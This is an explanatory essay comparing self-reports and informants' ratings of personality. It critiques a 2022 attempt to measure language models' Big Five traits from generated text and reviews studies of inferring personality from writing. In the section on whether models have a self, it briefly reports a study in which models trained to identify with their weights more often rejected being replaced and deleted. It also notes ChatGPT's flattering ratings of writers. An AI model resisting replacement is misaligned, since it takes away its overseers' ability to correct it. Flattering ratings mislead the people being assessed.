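All the scores are in standard units. Each weight, β, shows how much a rating contributes when the other rating stays the same. With two predictors, the weight for the self-rating is

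β₁ = (r of self with behaviour − r of informants with behaviour × r of self with informants) / (1 − (r of self with informants)²)

Self-ratings correlated with the time people spent listening to music at .40, and informants' ratings did so at .34. The two kinds of rating correlated with each other at .32. When both are used to predict listening time, the standardised regression weight for self-ratings is therefore (.40 − .34 × .32) / (1 − .32²) = .29 / .90 = .32. The weight for informants' ratings was .23. Together, the two ratings correlated with listening time at .46, higher than either alone.

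Adding the informants' ratings to the self-ratings significantly improved the prediction for seven of the 20 behaviours, and adding the self-ratings to the informants' ratings also did so for seven. In both cases the share of variance explained rose by an average of four percentage points, and the combined correlation averaged .33. Regression weights are fitted to the sample, so the prediction would improve slightly even if the second source added no information. But that doesn't easily explain a gain as large as the 14 percentage points that informants' ratings added for attending class.

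### What the tie depends on

The informants predicted the students' daily behaviour as well as the students did, which is impressive because the students had some advantages. The students could control their own behaviour, and having just described themselves, they might have tried to live up to the description. Many of the informants were relatives or friends from home who rarely saw the student on campus.

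The criterion may have favoured the informants, since the research assistants who coded the recordings were also outside observers. Vazire and Mehl answer that the assistants counted what they heard in short clips, while an informant summed up years of acquaintance in a single number, much as the students did for themselves. Their answer seems right for behaviours like watching television, which leave little room for interpretation.

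The list of behaviours is a more serious limit. A microphone can pick up laughter and phone calls, but not worry or a decision to keep a promise. Vazire and Mehl also couldn't score broader acts such as helping someone or showing respect, which matter more to most people's idea of character. Both averages of .26 describe these 20 audible behaviours, and a different list might have favoured either the person or their friends and family. The sample was also small. With about 80 students, a correlation of .26 for a single behaviour is compatible with a true value from about .04 to .46.

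Vazire and Mehl also examined whether each side judged some kinds of behaviour better than others. They had eight assistants rate how desirable, observable and automatic each behaviour was. Only desirability made a significant difference, and only for the informants, who were more accurate about more desirable behaviours. Twenty behaviours were too few to support a theory, and Vazire later tested one on a wider range of traits.

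### The self–other knowledge asymmetry model

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts who will judge a trait better based on its observability and evaluativeness. People should judge their own hard-to-observe traits, such as anxiety, better than others can, because they have access to their own thoughts and feelings. Others should be better judges of highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves objectively. Talkativeness is easy to see and fairly neutral, so both the person and others should judge it well.

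The second prediction doesn't depend on people flattering themselves. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), an essay for general readers, Vazire writes that motives distort self-perception in many directions. One person may need to feel brilliant, while another plays down a real talent, and either tendency makes self-ratings less accurate.

Observers may also have better evidence, because judging a trait involves comparing people. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* gives the example of a rude airline clerk. A traveller who ignores the rudeness and takes the boarding pass learns little about their own personality, because that reaction seems natural to them. Someone further back in the queue who sees one traveller shrug and the next shout can compare the two.

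To test the model, Vazire collected self-ratings from 165 people, plus ratings of each person from four friends and up to four strangers, and compared the ratings with how the participants did on a set of tasks. According to Science 2.0, a science news site, the participants took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, in which the researchers watched who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter on what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders later watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

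The results, as Vazire reports them in the National Humanities Center essay, were as follows:

| Traits | Property that matters | More accurate source |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, self-esteem | Hard to observe | Self |
| Talkativeness, assertiveness | Easy to observe | No difference between self and friends |
| Intelligence, creativity | Highly evaluative | Friends |

The anxiety result is persuasive because observers coded visible nervous movements, which should have favoured the friends' ratings if anyone's, yet the self-ratings predicted those movements better. The self-esteem result is harder to interpret. The person's own view comes close to defining the trait, so few criteria would not favour self-report. Vazire and Mehl had already pointed out that researchers can't measure deliberate inner experiences without relying on what people report about them.

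Vazire's *Knowing Others and Being Known* explains how friends and family can be biased about a person's intelligence and attractiveness and still judge them more accurately than the person does. Friends and family often rated participants more favourably than the participants rated themselves. But they gave their highest ratings to the participants who were the most intelligent or attractive, whereas self-ratings were almost unrelated to participants' actual intelligence or attractiveness.

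In the National Humanities Center essay, Vazire claims that people who know us well are better placed than we are to judge our overt behaviour, including how assertive we are. In the test, however, self-ratings and friends' ratings did not differ in accuracy for such behaviour. The results fit only a narrower version of the model, in which observable traits are easy for everyone to judge and friends have an advantage only when a trait is also highly evaluative.

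The two predictions can also conflict. Insecurity is hard to observe, which should favour the person, but it is also undesirable, which should favour others. Vazire, replying to readers on the National Humanities Center (2010) site, suggested that strangers and even friends have difficulty detecting such traits, and that very close others, such as a spouse, are probably the best judges. That is plausible, but it makes the model harder to test, because if friends judge these traits poorly, the explanation could always be that they weren't close enough.

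### Later tests

Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, used the recorder again. They followed 87 people for two days and compared their behaviour with Big Five ratings from the participants, informants and strangers. The effects were modest, but self-ratings and informants' ratings both had some validity for most of the traits. Strangers' ratings had some validity for extraversion, the most observable trait. These results fit the earlier finding that self-ratings and informants' ratings are both useful. They are less helpful on the asymmetry, because both kinds of rating can be valid without either being better, and a sample of 87 is too small to separate two modest correlations reliably.

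A larger study examined abilities instead of personality. The advantage of abilities is that researchers can test them. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 448 Austrian pupils, aged about 14 or 18, on six abilities. The pupils rated themselves, and two randomly chosen classmates rated each of them. The table gives the correlations between these ratings and the test scores.

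| Ability | Self, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Self, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal intelligence | .08 | .26 | .19 | .28 |
| Numerical intelligence | .43 | .46 | .53 | .36 |
| Spatial intelligence | .10 | .14 | .31 | .16 |
| Creativity | .34 | .22 | .32 | .28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | .37 | .02 | .39 | .13 |
| Managing other people's emotions | .46 | −.01 | .48 | .19 |

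Most of the researchers' predictions failed. Based on Vazire's result, they had expected classmates to judge creativity better than the pupils themselves, but both groups judged it with some accuracy and the pupils did slightly better. They had also expected classmates to notice who was good at managing other people's emotions, but at age 14 the classmates' ratings were unrelated to the test scores.

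The results for intelligence fit the model least well. Because intelligence is highly evaluative, classmates should have judged all three kinds better than the pupils themselves did. They clearly did so only for verbal intelligence at age 14. At 18, pupils judged their own numerical intelligence substantially better than their classmates did. Neubauer and colleagues point to the constant feedback pupils receive on their mathematics at school. Perhaps regular test results reduce how much a strong wish to be clever distorts pupils' views of themselves.

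However, the study isn't a close replication. Vazire used friends as raters, while this study used classmates, many of whom weren't close to the pupil. Pupils also rated themselves right after each test, when their sense of how it had gone was fresh, but rated their classmates only at the end of the session. For the emotional abilities, the criterion was a questionnaire in which pupils chose among possible responses to a described situation, so it measured answers their classmates had never seen rather than how they treated people.

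Some of the pattern has held up in further work by the same group. *Believing in one's abilities*, a review of their studies, reports that others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did. Both often had some insight into the person's numerical intelligence and creativity, and people mostly knew more than others about their own emotional abilities. So the advantage of self-report for inner life has held up better than the idea that people are generally poor judges of their own desirable qualities. Vazire had called the model only "a first stab" at the problem in *Simine Vazire*, an Association for Psychological Science interview.

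### Deciding whom to ask

These studies give researchers a reason to choose a source separately for each trait. The person is probably the better source for anxiety. A friend will do about as well for talkativeness and may do better for verbal intelligence. Asking both makes sense where the budget allows, since each can know things the other doesn't.

The choice also depends on what the score is meant to predict. Vazire imagines a woman called Laura who says she is shy, although her friends say she isn't. Laura may be thinking of how much she worries about other people's opinions, while her friends may be thinking of how much she talks. A psychologist would do better to use Laura's own answer to predict how she will feel at a party, and her friends' answers to predict how much she will talk there.

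## The 2022 study that treated generated text as self-report

In 2022, Karra and colleagues set out to measure the Big Five traits of language models, starting with base models such as OpenAI's GPT-2. As an analogue of self-report, they prompted each model with questionnaire statements, let it write freely, and scored the text for traits.

### Why they built on self-report

Karra and colleagues did not use the questionnaire in the usual way because they considered it infeasible to collect answers in that format. A base model produces a string of words that may not contain any of the questionnaire's five answer options. Later researchers did get ratings from newer models, but GPT-2 could provide only free text.

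They also explain in the paper's 2023 revision that they did not use peers because building on self-report avoids "the design choices needed to qualify suitable peers". A researcher who wanted peer-reports on GPT-2 would have to decide, for instance, whether the peers should be human users or other models, and how much of GPT-2's text they should have seen. Such choices can matter a great deal, since in the human studies family members agreed with the target far better than colleagues or strangers did.

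In the first version of their paper, Karra and colleagues considered asking users to fill in a questionnaire about how they perceive the models, but wrote that this, "while feasible, is not in the scope of our work". They don't claim that a model can't have peers. Their argument is based on convenience, which explains why they started with self-report but doesn't show that it suits a language model better than peer-report does.

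Karra and colleagues hypothesized that the text a prompted model writes carries the personality traits of its training data. They expected this because other researchers had found that language models absorb stereotypes about gender and race from the human writing they learn from. To test the hypothesis, they scored samples of the training data as well as the models' responses and checked whether the two matched.

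They also had a precedent for scoring written answers. In 2020, Derek Mracek scored people's written responses to a self-report questionnaire with a zero-shot classifier, a model that estimates whether a label fits a text without having been trained on examples of that label. According to Karra and colleagues, these scores correlated strongly with the same people's questionnaire scores on each trait. This is encouraging evidence for the scoring method, but the people in that test were describing themselves, and the result doesn't show whether GPT-2 does anything comparable.

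### From a statement to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers give the model one of the fifty IPIP statements as a prompt, and the model continues the text.
2. They repeat this 30 times for each statement, which produces 1,500 responses per model.
3. For each response, a zero-shot classifier estimates which of two opposite labels, such as "extraversion" and "introversion", fits better.
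4. They convert this probability to a score from 1 to 5, and take the median of the scores for each trait.

The repetition is necessary because GPT-2's output is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one of the 40 most probable, favouring the likelier ones. The same statement can therefore lead to quite different responses. Each prompt is processed without the earlier statements or responses, so the order of the statements can't affect the results, as it might with a person who remembers previous answers.

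The classifier uses a method that Yin, Hay and Roth proposed in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) for labelling texts on any subject. They turned each label into a sentence, such as "this text is about sports", and asked whether that sentence follows from the text. A model can learn to judge this from pairs of sentences that people have marked as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Karra and colleagues used a smaller, faster copy of BART-large-MNLI, a model trained on 433,000 such pairs. They gave it each response together with sentences of the form "This response is characterized by extraversion."

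The study considered three ways of setting up the labels. The simplest uses a single label for each trait and treats a low probability for "extraversion" as a sign of introversion. But a response about the weather would also get a low probability, because it has nothing to do with extraversion, and would then count as introverted.

Another option is to give the classifier a label for each end of the trait and have it compare entailment with contradiction separately for each. This leaves out the classifier's estimate that the text is neutral, so Karra and colleagues thought a low result still couldn't distinguish text that contradicts the label from text that is irrelevant to it.

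They preferred a version in which the two labels compete directly. It uses only the entailment scores, and the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. If a is the entailment score for the high end of the trait and b the score for the low end, the usual formula for such a choice is

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

and the trait score is

score = 1 + 4p

A response unrelated to the trait should support both labels about equally, so p is about .5 and the score is 3, the middle of the scale, rather than misleadingly low.

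For example, in one of GPT-2's published responses to the prompt "I don't talk a lot", the narrator claims to be "more of an introvert" who is "less than happy to take time to talk", but then wants to "be able to talk a lot". Suppose the classifier gives this response an entailment score of −1 for extraversion and 0 for introversion. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Then p is .37 / (.37 + 1), or .27, and the trait score is 1 + 4 × .27 = 2.08, which is moderately introverted.

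The reversed statements need no special treatment here, because the classifier scores the response itself. Introverted text gets a low score whichever statement came before it.

The result can depend on how much of the response the classifier receives. Karra and colleagues compared scoring the whole response, scoring only its first sentence, and scoring every sentence and taking the median. In the example, the first sentence sounds introverted and might have a p of .05, for a score of 1.2. The second might have a p of .70, for a score of 3.8. The response would then score 2.08 as a whole, 1.2 on its first sentence, and 2.5 on the median of its sentences. In the test, the choice made no difference for three of the four models in the first version, because they wrote only single sentences, but it did change the spread of GPT-2's scores.

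The competing labels only partly solve the problem of irrelevant text. If the entailment scores are −4 for extraversion and −6 for introversion, neither label fits, but p is still .88 and the trait score is 4.5. A response can therefore look very extraverted just because "introversion" fits it even worse. A score of 3 is also ambiguous, since it can come from a moderately sociable narrator, a response with conflicting sentences, or a response about something else.

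### How far the classifier can be trusted

A person's questionnaire score depends on their ratings and a fixed scoring rule. In this study, the score also depends on another model's reading of the generated text, and there are several reasons to doubt that reading.

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), whose *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* Karra and colleagues cite, found that similar classifiers were unstable at applying labels even when they judged entailment well. They trained the same kind of model five times on the sentence pairs used to train BART-large-MNLI, with different settings and random starting points. All five models judged about 90% of new sentence pairs correctly, but their accuracy ranged from 27% to 50% when they sorted questions from Yahoo's question-and-answer site into ten topics.

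Ma and colleagues also shuffled the words of each text. The classifier kept the same label for about 85% of news articles and film reviews, which suggests that it relied heavily on individual words and little on their order. This is a serious weakness for judging personality, because "I talk a lot and don't worry" and "I worry a lot and don't talk" use the same words to describe different personalities.

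More recent tests confirm that this type of classifier performs modestly. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 sets of labelled texts, using F1, a measure that reaches 1 only when a classifier finds every case of a label and raises no false alarms. The full-size BART-large-MNLI averaged .51. It did well at telling positive from negative opinions (.84) but poorly at identifying emotions (.41). The best newer model averaged .72 but reached only .49 on emotions. None of the tasks involved personality, which is arguably harder than emotion to infer from a few sentences. Replacing the classifier with a modern language model may not be enough either. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) treats it as an open question whether models such as GPT-4 can reliably infer the Big Five from text without training for the task.

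The first version of the paper labels the low end of openness "closeness". Karra and colleagues evidently mean a closed mind, but the word normally means intimacy, so a classifier that goes by ordinary usage could easily give a low openness score to a response about a warm friendship.

Some of the study's results also look odd. Extraversion was the most prominent trait in a collection of good and featured Wikipedia articles. Encyclopedia articles mostly state facts and have no sociable narrator, so the classifier was presumably reacting to something else, such as a positive tone or mentions of public events. Scores for all five traits also leaned towards the high end in all four training datasets.

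### The scores

The table gives the median scores from the first version of the paper, along with the number of statements that describe someone high or low in each trait. GPT-3 was GPT-2's much larger successor. Transformer-XL and XLNet were other base models of the period.

| Trait | Statements describing a high scorer | Statements describing a low scorer | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Transformer-XL | XLNet |
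|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 | 5 | 3.07 | 3.94 | 3.43 | 3.63 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 4 | 3.41 | 4.19 | 3.86 | 3.64 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 | 4 | 3.18 | 3.66 | 3.96 | 3.73 |
| Emotional stability | 2 | 8 | 3.15 | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.01 |
| Openness | 7 | 3 | 2.97 | 3.78 | 4.02 | 3.55 |

Karra and colleagues interpret these scores much as a psychologist would interpret a person's. They take GPT-3's agreeableness score of 4.19 to reflect a more generous and empathetic personality, and its extraversion score of 3.94 to mean that its responses resemble those of extraverts.

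Some of the pattern may arise because the models simply continue in the spirit of each prompt. A model that did this should score like a person who agrees with every statement: in the middle on extraversion, low on emotional stability and high on openness. GPT-2 scored 3.07 on extraversion, as such a model would. Emotional stability was the lowest score for GPT-3, Transformer-XL and XLNet, and eight of the ten prompts for that trait describe someone moody or anxious.

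The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. Openness should be the highest score, but it is highest only for Transformer-XL, and for GPT-2 it is the lowest. GPT-3's extraversion should be close to 3, but it is not. Going along with the prompts probably accounts for part of the profile, and the models' own tendencies and the classifier's tendency to give high scores may account for the rest. Separate medians for the two kinds of statement would help to distinguish these causes. If a model tended to produce extraverted text whatever the prompt, its responses to both "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" would tend to be extraverted.

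In the revised version, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4.06 on extraversion, almost a full point above GPT-2. This difference doesn't establish that GPT-3.5-Turbo is more outgoing, because the two models were probably performing different tasks, even though the prompts and scoring were the same. GPT-2 continued the prompt, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is instruction-tuned, probably treated "I don't talk a lot" as a message from a quiet user and replied with, say, reassurance and an offer to chat. The classifier would probably rate such a reply as more extraverted than GPT-2's continuation.

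### Training data or prompt

Karra and colleagues tested their hypothesis by comparing GPT-2's text with WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI hadn't released the training portion, so the researchers used a sample of the held-out test set. They scored this sample, text that GPT-2 had written with no prompt, and GPT-2's responses to the questionnaire with the classifier.

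The researchers compared the sets of scores using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. If two sets of scores have the same shape but one lies half a point higher, the distance between them is .5. Without a prompt, the scores for GPT-2's text were very close to those for WebText, at distances of .025 to .102 depending on the trait. With the questionnaire prompts, the distances were all larger, at .139 to .630.

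The researchers concluded from the unprompted text that GPT-2 had inherited the traits of its training data, and they suggested that its questionnaire responses reflected both the data and the prompts. But training rewards a base model for imitating its data, so unprompted text should resemble that data in almost any respect, including sentence length and the share of sentences about football. A close match on the classifier's scores confirms that GPT-2 imitates web pages well, but it doesn't show that the scores measure personality in either the web pages or the model.

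The second result is a bigger problem because the reported personality scores all come from prompted text, which does not match the training data. Perhaps the prompts supply most of the trait content. A person who reads "I don't talk a lot" on a questionnaire can accept or reject it, and the psychologist records that choice. In the 2022 procedure, the model has to continue a text that already contains the statement. This is like a psychologist writing "I don't talk a lot" in someone's diary, asking that person to finish the entry, and treating the result as evidence of introversion.

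A model can still contradict the prompt, for instance with "but that changed when I moved to Madrid". The published examples suggest that GPT-2's text is more often consistent with the prompt. After "I am full of ideas", the narrator is "also a very creative person", and after "I feel comfortable around people", the narrator finds it nice to be around people.

Research from around the same time supports this concern. In *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava gave GPT-2 and similar models contexts such as personality descriptions and answers to personality questions, and found that the models' text reflected the traits in those contexts. If a description of an introvert can make GPT-2's text more introverted, a questionnaire statement that describes an introvert presumably can too.

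The two explanations are compatible, and a formula shows how. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of the many people whose writing is in its training data. In simplified form:

probability of a text after a prompt = sum over possible writers of (probability of that writer, given the prompt × probability that this writer would continue with the text)

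Suppose that 70% of the first-person writers in the training data are quiet and 30% are outgoing. Quiet writers are nine times as likely as outgoing ones to write "I don't talk a lot", and outgoing writers are nine times as likely as quiet ones to write "I am the life of the party". These figures are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is quiet rises from 70% to about 95% after the first statement, but falls to about 21% after the second. The average of the two probabilities is 58%.

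The prompts affect any single response much more than the training data do, but the data still affect the average. The questionnaire score could therefore carry some information about the typical writer in the data, as Karra and colleagues claim. Unprompted text would be more direct evidence, though, because the figure there is the full 70%.

### Trying to change the score

If the scores measure a model's traits, training the model on text by agreeable people should make it score higher on agreeableness. Karra and colleagues tried this with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new text.

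Karra and colleagues took their text from a 2019 competition run by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). According to Ecosyste.ms' *Data and Code for the 2019 SIOP Machine Learning Competition*, participants had answered five open-ended questions about how they would act in certain situations and completed a Big Five self-report. For each trait, Karra and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on the answers of people who scored above 4, so "text high in agreeableness" means text by people who described themselves as agreeable.

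| Trait measured | GPT-2 before | After fine-tuning on text high in that trait | After fine-tuning on text high in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.41 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.18 | 3.26 | 3.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.07 | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| Emotional stability | 3.15 | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Openness | 2.97 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

Fine-tuning on high-agreeableness text slightly lowered agreeableness, from 3.41 to 3.33. The first version of the paper nevertheless lists agreeableness among the traits that improved notably, and the revised version lists it among those that changed significantly. The other four traits rose after fine-tuning on the matching text.

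Those increases may have little to do with the intended trait. Text by people high in openness raised extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability more than the text matching each trait did. Agreeableness fell in all five fine-tuned copies. A likely explanation is that all the copies learned to write like people answering questions about how they would handle a situation, and that this change in style affected the classifier's scores. Karra and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning also shifted traits they hadn't meant to change, and leave more precise control to future work.

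They also tried a less direct method, training GPT-2 to classify texts as high or low in a trait and then using the altered model to write. Agreeableness rose this time, to 3.55, when they counted only texts scoring above 4.5 as high. But extraversion fell from 3.07 to 2.90 with a cut-off of 4 and rose to 3.25 with a cut-off of 4.5. There is no obvious reason why a working measure of extraversion would behave like this.

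### Whether a base model has a self to report on

A human self-report records how people see themselves, so a language model's text is analogous to it only if something in the model corresponds to a self-concept. GPT-2 can write "I'm more of an introvert", but it can also write that sentence for a character in a novel, in which case the sentence describes the character.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argues that language models sometimes form a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that this representation influences the text they generate next. On this account, a model that generates "I don't talk a lot" is producing what an imagined writer would say, much as a novelist does for a character, so the "I" is no evidence that the model is describing itself.

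The fifty statements also don't share one imagined writer. Kang and colleagues point out that a short description fits many people, so two separate runs from the same description will often produce people with conflicting traits. They don't regard this as an error, because each run picks a different person who fits. The 2022 procedure makes 1,500 separate runs per model, each beginning with a single sentence, so the resulting median is closer to an average over many imagined writers than to one respondent's score. A psychologist could likewise compute an extraversion score by giving each questionnaire item to a different person, but that score wouldn't be anyone's self-report.

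Later training makes the idea of a self more plausible. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models to play 275 roles, such as a jester and a consultant, and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' default assistant character. Lu and colleagues also examined the base model of one of the three and found nearly the same dimensions of character. The base model could thus already represent a wide range of characters, and further training made one of them the default. A chat model's "I" usually refers to that default character, so its self-reports have at least a stable candidate for the self, which GPT-2's text lacks.

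Even in newer models, what "I" refers to depends on training. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five models on statements that identified "I" with different things, such as the model's weights or its goals. Before this training, the models almost never judged an identical copy running elsewhere to be themselves. Afterwards, the versions that identified with their weights did so in 70% of responses, and the versions that identified with their goals did so in 80%. The training also affected choices that the statements didn't cover. For example, the versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete them.

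These results count against the view that no language model could have anything like a self-concept, since a self-description had consistent effects on the models' choices. They also suggest that a self-concept of this kind has to come from a model's training. Nothing in GPT-2's training on web pages linked "I" to GPT-2 rather than to whoever had written the page.

### The reply that the method describes only text

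Karra and colleagues could answer that their method doesn't require the model to have a self. They define a model's personality as the presence of human-like characteristics of the kind personality tests measure, and they look for these in its output. A company that wants a friendly virtual assistant may want to know whether a model tends to write friendly text, but it doesn't need to know whether the model has a self.

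This reply answers the objection about the missing self and is the most defensible reading of the study, but it removes most of the reason for comparing the score to self-report. If the score only summarizes visible text, it draws on none of the private knowledge that makes people's self-reports valuable. And because an outside classifier assigns the score, the procedure may be closer to peer-report.

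The reply doesn't remove the objection about the prompts either. A tendency in text is useful to know about if it appears in more than one setting, but the questionnaire scores describe what a model writes after fifty particular sentences, most of which already describe a personality. The company with the virtual assistant would want evidence that a model with a high agreeableness score also writes agreeable replies to complaints about a late parcel. In their review of the field, *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024) place the 2022 study among attempts to measure models' own personalities, which assume that models acquire traits in training and that tests designed for humans can measure them. They conclude that researchers had not yet established the second assumption.

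## What a reader can learn about personality from someone's writing

Scoring a model's text for traits assumes that text reveals the traits of whoever produced it. Researchers can test this assumption on people by comparing what readers infer from their letters and diaries with how they and their friends describe them. If readers learn little about people from their writing, there is less reason to trust a classifier's trait scores for a few sentences by GPT-2.

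### Strangers who see only text

The meta-analyses by Connelly and Ones include a few studies in which strangers knew the target only through text. In one, the strangers read what targets had written about their deepest thoughts and feelings about themselves. In another, they chatted with the target online.

These strangers, who judged targets from text, barely agreed with each other. The uncorrected correlation between two of them ranged from .09 for emotional stability to .23 for extraversion, while strangers who could both see and hear the target agreed at .28 to .48. Text had the lowest interrater reliability of any medium for four of the five traits, and for agreeableness it was about level with silent images and video (.18 against .17). Even strangers who judged openness from things like a target's bedroom, web page or favourite songs agreed more than those who judged it from text (.42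 against .11).

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a researcher would need 14 such readers to reach a reliability of .80 for extraversion, and 41 for emotional stability. But the estimates come from only three or four samples for each trait, with about 240 targets in all, so the true figures could be much higher or lower.

Low agreement among strangers also doesn't prove that text contains less information. Strangers' ratings correlated weakly with the targets' self-ratings in all media (.08 to .22 before correction), and the medium made little difference. Faces and voices may mainly give strangers the same stereotypes to rely on.

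### Four letters from 155 Czechs

In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023) compared several sources of information on the same 155 Czechs, chosen to match the country's population in gender, age and education. Each person completed a 44-statement Big Five self-report. Someone with whom they had a frequent and sincere relationship, called the partner in the study, rated them on the same statements.

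Each participant then wrote four letters of 180 to 200 words:

- a cover letter for an attractive job
- a letter inviting a friend to join a wonderful holiday
- a complaint to the authorities about a problem at home
- an apology to someone close after a broken promise

Two people, a woman of 65 and a man of 35, read all 620 letters and rated the writers' traits. Both had degrees in subjects other than psychology and some training in what the Big Five mean. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, rated the letters on the same scales. It received one letter and one trait at a time, with no indication that four letters came from the same person. Derner and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt, placing the instructions before or after the letter and including or omitting a description of the trait. They ran each version five times and averaged the answers.

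The table shows how strongly each source's ratings correlated with the self-reports. The last column gives the range across the four prompts.

| Trait | Partner | Older reader | Younger reader | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .70 | .09 | .01 | .01 to .04 |
| Agreeableness | .20 | .10 | .02 | .09 to .10 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .13 | .15 | .02 to .16 |
| Neuroticism | .42 | .00 | .01 | −.01 to .05 |
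| Openness | .42 | .03 | .03 | .06 to .09 |

Neither the human readers nor ChatGPT learned much from a letter. The contrast with the partners was greatest for extraversion, which partners judged very well and readers could hardly judge at all. The letters probably failed at the first step of Funder's realistic accuracy model, relevance, because an outgoing person and a shy one may complain about a noisy neighbour in much the same way.

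Some letters did seem to bring out particular traits. ChatGPT's ratings of conscientiousness from the holiday letters correlated with self-reports at .25 to .33, and the older reader's at .25. For agreeableness, ChatGPT did best on the complaints, at .21 to .28. This makes sense, because a complaint gives a disagreeable person a chance to be rude. But four letters and five traits make twenty combinations, so one or two of the better results could be due to chance.

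Neuroticism was almost impossible to detect. Derner and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that readers can't judge it from text that isn't about the writer. Applicants who are worried also have good reason not to show it in a cover letter.

The table understates what someone could learn from all four letters, because each rating rests on only one. If r is the correlation between ratings of a single text and self-reports, and s is the correlation between the ratings of two texts by the same person, then averaging over k texts gives

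r of the average = r × √(k / [1 + (k − 1)s])

Suppose r is .10 and s is .20. Averaging four letters would raise the correlation to .16, and averaging ten would raise it to .19. Both are still far below most of the partners' figures.

Derner and colleagues treated the self-report as the true score, so a reader who noticed something the writer had missed would have scored lower. They report only how well the readers agreed with the self-reports, though they could also have compared the readers' ratings with the partners' ratings.

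### ChatGPT's positivity bias

ChatGPT tended to give flattering ratings, scoring most writers as extraverted, agreeable and emotionally stable whatever they had said about themselves. It recognized introversion in at most 13 of the 168 letters by people who described themselves as introverted, and in none with one prompt. The human readers recognized it in 57 and 32 of them. ChatGPT recognized high neuroticism in between 11 and 62 of the 200 letters by people who described themselves as high in it.

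The older human reader rated 60% of the letters by neurotic people as high in neuroticism, but she gave high ratings to about the same share of the letters by people low in neuroticism. She rated only 17% of those letters as low, and her ratings did not correlate with the writers' self-reports.

Derner and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT outperformed the human readers on most measures. This conclusion depends heavily on measures of distance, such as the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between ratings and self-reports. By this measure, ChatGPT's ratings of agreeableness with the best prompt were closer to the writers' self-reports than those of the writers' partners, who knew them well. On a scale from 0 to 4, ChatGPT's error was .94, compared with 1.03 for the partners and 1.26 and 1.35 for the two readers.

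But most participants described themselves as agreeable, so a rater can get close by giving everyone a high score. Judging by the study's averages and standard deviations, rating every writer a 3 without reading anything would have produced an error of only .87. For all five traits, giving everyone the average self-rating would have produced smaller errors than ChatGPT or either reader did. ChatGPT's small errors are therefore weak evidence that it can tell people apart. The correlations test that ability, and on agreeableness the partners' correlation was about twice ChatGPT's.

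### Two hundred Facebook posts

Results were better when the model had more text. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 200 most recent status updates of 1,000 Facebook users. The users had completed a 100-statement IPIP questionnaire through an app active from 2007 to 2012. The average update had 17 words, so the models had about 3,400 words per person. The models rated the updates in batches of 20, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

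The models' personality estimates correlated with self-reports at .29 on average, with .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4. GPT-4's correlations ranged from .26 for conscientiousness to .33 for openness. Models that other researchers had trained specifically to predict personality from status updates had averaged .37. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached most of their accuracy well before the 200th update.

Peters and Matz ran every rating three times, and the repeated ratings correlated at .73 to .96. Two human readers would agree far less, but these correlations compare the same model's ratings of the same text, and a model can make the same mistake three times. The correlation of .29 is the better guide to how much the ratings reveal.

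On Facebook posts, both models tended to rate people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than those people rated themselves, the opposite of what ChatGPT did with the Czech letters. Derner and colleagues had suggested that ChatGPT's positivity bias comes from training that rewards pleasant answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 showed opposite biases in the two studies. The kind of text probably matters too, since people complain on Facebook but try to be charming in a job application, a holiday invitation or an apology.

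### Diaries, streams of thought and interviews

More recent studies disagree about how well language models can do this without special training. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score the Big Five from what one group of participants said while thinking aloud and from another group's daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know the participant typically do. Averaging all seven models' scores gave the best agreement. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

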